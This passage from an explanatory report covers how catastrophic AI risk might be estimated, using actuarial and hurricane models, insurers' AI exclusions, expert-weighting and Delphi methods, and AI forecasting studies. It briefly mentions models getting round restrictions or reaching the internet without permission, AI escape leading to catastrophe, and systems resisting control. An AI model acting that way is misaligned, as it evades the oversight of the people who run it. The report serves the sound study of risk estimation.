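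Walters and Morin explain how such models get round the shortage of claims. An analyst uses weather records to estimate how often hurricanes of each strength, size and path occur, and the computer then simulates thousands of them. Engineers estimate how much damage a given wind speed does to each type of building, and the insurer adds the details of its policies. For each area, the expected yearly loss is:

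expected loss = hurricanes per year × average of (property value × share destroyed)

The model averages over all the simulated storms, weighting each by its probability. It can therefore estimate what a storm from the 1930s would cost if it struck today's buildings, even though no insurer has useful claims data from that storm. But Walters and Morin warn that the past 100 years of storms may not represent the next 100, so the model can still be wrong.

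Insurers adopted these models widely after Andrew. Churney and Ma report that only three very small Florida companies became insolvent after the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. Better models probably helped, but they weren't the only reason. Insurers had also raised their prices and cut back in Florida, and the state had set up its own insurer and a reinsurance fund.

Loss estimates still depend on judgement when modellers agree on the storm. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives three modelling companies' estimates of what Hurricane Andrew would cost insurers if it followed the same track today. Two estimate about $100 billion, and Clark's present company estimates $70 billion. If the storm had passed 50 miles further north and hit Miami directly, the figure would exceed $200 billion.

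### How insurers have treated AI risk

Most insurance policies were written without AI in mind, so they neither promise to cover losses caused by AI nor exclude them. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, September 2026) describes a report which found that most insurers' policies still did neither, and that this could lead to disputes over claims.

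Other insurers have begun to exclude AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and the professional policies that cover mistakes in a company's work, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

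The insurance industry disagrees about how broadly policies should exclude AI. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Companies now use AI for so much of their work that an insurer could argue that almost any claim involves it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead rewriting their policies to state that they cover AI, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

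A few companies sell insurance for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. An insurer can price this kind of failure because it can test the chatbot beforehand on thousands of questions.

Failures that affect many customers at once are much harder to insure than separate ones. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. If 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI, the expected total loss is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay between about $80 million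 and $120 million in most years. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

Correlated losses also leave insurers with little to learn from. If the companies would all have failed together, ten years without a claim gives the insurer only ten observations, even though it has 100,000 policy-years of experience, so n in the credibility formula is ten. Those ten years are weak evidence that the risk is tiny, because even a risk of 1% a year would leave a 90% chance of seeing no claims.

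Missing data is a problem for ordinary AI losses too. Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist, told a podcast that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. The journalist Martin Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that her new company aims to give insurers the evidence they need to price AI. She therefore benefits if insurers believe they lack that evidence, though the spread of exclusions suggests that many do.

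An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses, because it can't estimate them, or because it fears they will all occur at once, so an exclusion isn't a forecast that AI will cause a disaster. Hogarth and Kunreuther cite floods and nuclear accidents as earlier risks that private insurers could not carry alone and that governments partly took on. Exclusions also mostly apply to claims a company might face in court, such as one over bad advice from a chatbot. They are not evidence of what insurers think about human extinction, which insurance couldn't usefully cover because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

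Actuarial bodies have mostly written about how actuaries should use AI in their own work. None appears to have published a probability of an AI catastrophe, which is unsurprising given how actuaries normally make estimates.

### Applying actuarial methods to catastrophic AI risk

Without any new data, experts on AI could state how much weight they give to their prior and how much to recent evidence, as actuaries do with the credibility factor Z. If two experts both estimate a risk at 5%, but one gives the prior as much weight as ten years of evidence and the other as much as 1,000 years, the first should change their estimate much more after another quiet or alarming year.

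They could also divide the problem as hurricane modellers do, and use records of smaller events to estimate the parts that can be counted. AI companies now disclose cases in which a model got round a restriction or reached the internet without permission. If companies reported these cases consistently, the reports would be the equivalent of a record of storms, and an analyst could use them to estimate how often such failures happen per million uses.

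Analysts of AI risk have no equivalent of the engineers' damage curves. Engineers have tested building materials in high winds and seen what past hurricanes did to houses, but nobody has seen an AI system's escape lead to mass deaths. If analysts established that a serious escape happens once a year, but experts put the chance that one leads to a catastrophe anywhere between one in 100 and one in a million, estimates of the yearly risk would still differ by a factor of 10,000.

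AI systems also change much faster than Florida's coastline did, so a record of AI incidents could be out of date within months. An analyst would have to keep adjusting old incidents to present conditions, as Walters and Morin do with old storms, but there is no agreed measure of how much more dangerous a new model is than an older one.

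## Methods for improving expert estimates of AI risk

Analysts of AI catastrophe have to rely mostly on expert judgement, because they can't improve an estimate by collecting more claims, as actuaries can. They can change how they question experts, how much weight they give each expert and how they combine the answers. Whether these changes help depends on what is wrong with the estimates. An expert might give a different answer on another day (individual noise) or give ranges that are too narrow. A whole field might share a mistaken assumption (shared bias), or experts might answer a different question from the one the analyst meant to ask.

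### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known method of weighting experts, the "classical model", in 1988. The analyst asks experts about the quantities of interest and also asks them "seed questions" from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the experts don't know (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*).

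For each question, every expert gives three estimates, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These estimates create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With ten seed questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

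T = 2N × sum of s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, p is the share of true values that should fall in each range, and s is the share that did. The score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

Suppose an expert's counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), which is 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives a T of 0.89, which corresponds to a score of about 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, the sum is 0.751, T is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

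| Below the 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.002 |

The expert in the fourth row gave ranges that were far too narrow. The expert in the last row mostly guessed too low, and gets the same score. The expert in the second row may have given ranges so wide that they could hardly miss, and ten questions are too few to penalise such wide ranges heavily.

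The model therefore also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers every expert's answers and the true value, with 10% added at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated an expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that background. If the background runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 for her three points scores 0.55. An expert whose range is half as wide, at 40, 50 and 60, scores 1.15.

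An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Suppose the expert with a calibration score of 0.83 gave wider ranges on every question than the one with 0.002. The products of their scores are about 0.456 and 0.002, so the first expert gets 99.5% of the weight. Colson and Cooke explain that calibration scores usually differ between experts by several orders of magnitude, but information scores differ by a factor of only about three, so nobody can make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges. The analyst also sets a minimum calibration score, below which experts get no weight, choosing the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

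Such weights can change a risk estimate a great deal. If the first expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the second puts it at 20%, the weighted average is 1.1%, compared with 10.5% if they count equally. If the two estimates are swapped, the weighted average is 19.9%. The experts' answers to ten questions about other subjects would largely determine whose estimate the average reflects.

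### Tests of performance weights

Experts differ in calibration. Colson and Cooke report that in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested whether luck could explain such differences, using 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They repeatedly shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel to see what luck alone would produce. In the real panels, the best experts did better, and experts differed more from one another, than luck would explain.

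To test the weights fairly, Cooke and colleagues set them using about 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest, averaging over every possible split (45 for a study with ten questions). Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in five million times.

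The gain from performance weighting came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights; a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Equal weights did slightly better for an analyst worried mainly about overconfidence.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier validation in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. The researchers had scored the forecasts on the same seed questions they used to set the weights, and had measured success with the same formula they used to calculate the weights, which multiplies calibration by information. A later test split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts. This answers the first objection but not the second, because the test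 still used that formula to measure success.

Another objection is that experts answer too few seed questions to measure their calibration reliably. Colson and Cooke calculate that a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance that three or more of ten true values will fall outside her 90% ranges, so some good experts will get little weight through bad luck. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who argued that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference in calibration of 0.1.

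Calleo adds that the seed questions may not be independent. If one surprising event affects many of the answers, every expert will miss in the same direction, and the score will count one mistake several times. In simulations, a test based on the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it was meant to reject 5%. In three real studies of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind may not help much, because under Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them holds no more information than about 15 independent questions.

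### Seed questions for AI

Dependence between questions would be a serious problem for AI, because faster progress raises scores on many tests at once. The expert in the last row of the table could have made just one mistake, about the pace of progress. If her ten questions were equivalent to only five independent ones, T would halve and her score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06.

An analyst could reduce the problem by mixing seed questions about benchmark scores with others about company revenue, security incidents, new laws and laboratory trial results. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because how well experts answer them may not reflect their skill in the field. AI has many suitable questions that resolve within months.

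It is much less clear that these questions identify people who can judge the risk of a catastrophe. Colson and Cooke's ideal target for expert judgement is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, where experts have related measurements, such as its toxicity in other animals. They also cite risk analyst Granger Morgan's warning that nobody may have predictive expertise about outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which some experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which none do. A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on how companies, governments and AI systems will behave.

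No published study appears to have tested seed questions for catastrophic AI risk. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. If seed questions about AI gave the same result, weighting experts by their performance would tend to leave the average estimate about the same but make it depend on fewer people.

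Seed questions could still show that experts' ranges are too narrow, and they could reveal a shared bias if the whole panel missed in the same direction. Cooke's model wouldn't correct that bias, because it changes only the experts' weights, not their answers.

### Averaging, training and feedback

Averaging experts' estimates reduces noise, but how well it works depends on what the analyst averages. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6. This is as narrow as either expert's range, and both experts think it is almost certainly wrong. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a wide distribution that allows for either expert being right.

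The same choice affects single best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of the experts' medians was 533. When the researchers averaged the experts' whole distributions instead, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200.

Over 570 such questions, averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their averaged distributions, and 1.65 times as large as using the best performance-weighted forecast. Cooke and colleagues call the second figure a 65% reduction in error, but dividing an error by 1.65 reduces it by only 39%. The benefit of performance weights may also be overstated, because the researchers seem to have set the weights using the same questions. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the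 two equal-weight methods, so asking experts for ranges seems worthwhile even if an analyst only wants one number.

Experts on AI disagree so strongly that an average may describe nobody's view. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. An analyst who thinks each group equally likely to be right can reasonably use 10%. But the average hides the reason for the disagreement, and a government given only the 10% figure won't know that new evidence could move it almost to zero or double it. Asking experts for belief and plausibility separately would show more of what they don't know, without reducing their ignorance.

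Training and feedback mainly correct ranges that are too narrow. Feedback improved calibration in the Adamses' experiment with word pairs, and overconfidence almost disappeared among trained teams in Moore and colleagues' forecasting tournament. Colson and Cooke list training in probability and testing the questions on a few people first as normal steps of an elicitation.

No one knows whether these gains carry over to forecasts for 2100. They carried over only partly between tasks in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment, and the tournament's questions all resolved soon enough to score. Longer forecasts also depend on more assumptions that feedback never tests. A forecaster who learns from this year's benchmarks that her ranges are too narrow can widen her range for next year's scores, but she can't work out from that how likely a very capable system is to resist control.

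A single probability is also harder to correct than a range. If events that an expert gives a 2% chance happen 10% of the time, she should say 10% instead. But she can learn this only from the outcomes of many 2% forecasts, and the correction may be wrong for a different kind of event. Researchers could at least test how long training helps by giving it to a random half of a panel and comparing the two halves on AI questions that resolve after one, three and ten years.

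### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round, they see the group's anonymised answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading the reasons can reveal that two people understood a question differently. The method therefore corrects individual noise and some ambiguity, but not a mistake that everyone shares, and it may make people more confident in that mistake by showing them how many others agree.

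*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest Delphi study of AI risks. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. They rated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant knowledge, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

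For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% if organisations and governments took no further measures. The experts also estimated the risks if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them.

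| Risk | No further measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (systems with goals that conflict with people's) | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are much higher than most estimates of extinction risk, but the threshold is also much lower. A repeat of Hurricane Andrew, which few people would call an existential catastrophe, could reach it on cost alone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 800 million people by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%.

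The figures also do not give the chance that at least one of the catastrophes will happen, which the experts did not estimate. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if one event would trigger all of them. Many of the categories overlap. For example, Saeri and colleagues suggest that an AI system that helped to make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

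Saeri and colleagues caution that their panel members are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a proven record, so their probabilities may be less well calibrated. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and each rated the dangers closest to their own work. The paper describes its figures as summaries of what experts believe rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies". MIT's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits that distinction in one headline, which states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

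Some ambiguity remained after three rounds. An expert could choose "catastrophic" on the basis of money, deaths or the loss of democratic rights, which aren't equally bad. A loss of $50 billion fell into a gap between the two highest levels. The experts were also confused about how to rate harm to AI systems, because the scale covered only harm to people and institutions. In later rounds, the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

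The rounds didn't settle the largest disagreements about severity either. Experts still differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record.

### Workshops that turn benchmark scores into risk estimates

A benchmark score measures what an AI system can do on a test, but not how much harm it could cause. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to connect the two by asking security experts about one step in a cyberattack. They told the experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating malware without AI. The experts then considered five hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark, one at a time, and estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. The fastest human teams took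 seven minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest.

The experts thought that the models available then would raise the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve even the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

Very few people produced these figures. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues then excluded two who had misread the question. The online workshop lasted two hours and allowed 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read the material and make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time.

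The discussions may have corrected some misunderstandings. One expert lowered their probability estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. But participants were still unsure how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had and whether the AI model could solve the task every time or only once. Each of these could change the answer a lot, and organisers could settle them in advance by testing the question on a few people.

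The experts worked in two separate groups. One thought that a model able to solve hard technical problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that real attacks are messier than test problems, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. On the fourth task, the first group's estimates ran from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it, while both members of the second group settled on 33%. After discussion, people agreed more with their own group, and the two groups were further apart. With so few people this could be chance, but the result is a good reason not to treat agreement within one workshop as independent support.

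A larger follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. Suppose 50 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $160 million.

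Dividing a risk this way lets experts see whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the success rate or something else. It also multiplies their mistakes, so if all four numbers are twice as high as they should be, the result is 16 times too high.

Nine experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the AI tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results are more useful for showing which measurements are missing.

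The pilot study recommends experiments that directly measure how much AI helps people carry out a harmful task. These experiments can correct a bias that panel members share, because they test the panel's assumption against a measured result. For example, Active Site's laboratory trial showed that forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help novices, and more discussion probably wouldn't have revealed that mistake.

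### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now do much of a forecaster's work. In October 2025, human superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, a test that scores predictions of real events (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems' scores had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events.

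The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human baseline fixed in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

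The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the team of ten and trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding forecasters to an average can make it worse if the new ones are poor enough.

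Weighting can help improve expert estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's method to groups of language models and finds it most useful when some models are unreliable, because their answers to seed questions reveal which ones they are.

De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI forecaster can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and can base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates. He also describes flaws in these systems, including overconfidence and mistakes with probability. There are no base rates for AI catastrophe, so the systems lose much of their advantage in forecasting it.

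Governments also need answers to harder, conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if they passed a certain law. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that specialists expect gradual improvement. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because governments may be most likely to pass a strict law after an alarming incident. Catastrophe could then be more likely in the cases where the law exists, even though the law reduces the danger. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using a computer strategy game to test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, because they can replay the game from the same point and change one thing.

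Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September. AI forecasters seem to share the bias about AI progress of the people they learned from.

### Why 241 language models agree on 10%

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

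Kauk asked each model five times and averaged the answers. Individual answers varied a good deal between attempts, but the averages were fairly stable. It therefore makes sense to ask a model several times, although this only gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer and doesn't show whether that answer is right.

The models' agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because they learned from much of the same text, including surveys of experts on this question, and developers use similar methods to shape their answers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written.

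A simple formula shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of a large group. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasters is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, 241 models are as informative as about ten independent forecasters, and only as informative as two if the correlation is 0.5. The correlation is probably high for existential risk, but nobody can measure it because there is no outcome to compare the forecasts with.

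A narrow spread among models can therefore be mistaken for knowledge. In Murray and colleagues' cyberattack study, language models simulating experts also gave narrower ranges than the human experts, and lower estimates of the total risk. An analyst who replaced a human panel with simulated experts would report less uncertainty without knowing more about the danger.

Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end of the range to about 13% for one at the most expensive end. Models that reasoned for longer gave almost the same estimate but a higher upper limit. Perhaps more capable models assess the risk more accurately, but they may also have retained more of what worried experts have written.

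Kauk suggests testing whether models give the same answers when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If they still gave estimates near 10%, their agreement would be stronger evidence. But they would still have been trained on most of the same arguments about AI, so 241 models would provide far fewer than 241 independent opinions.
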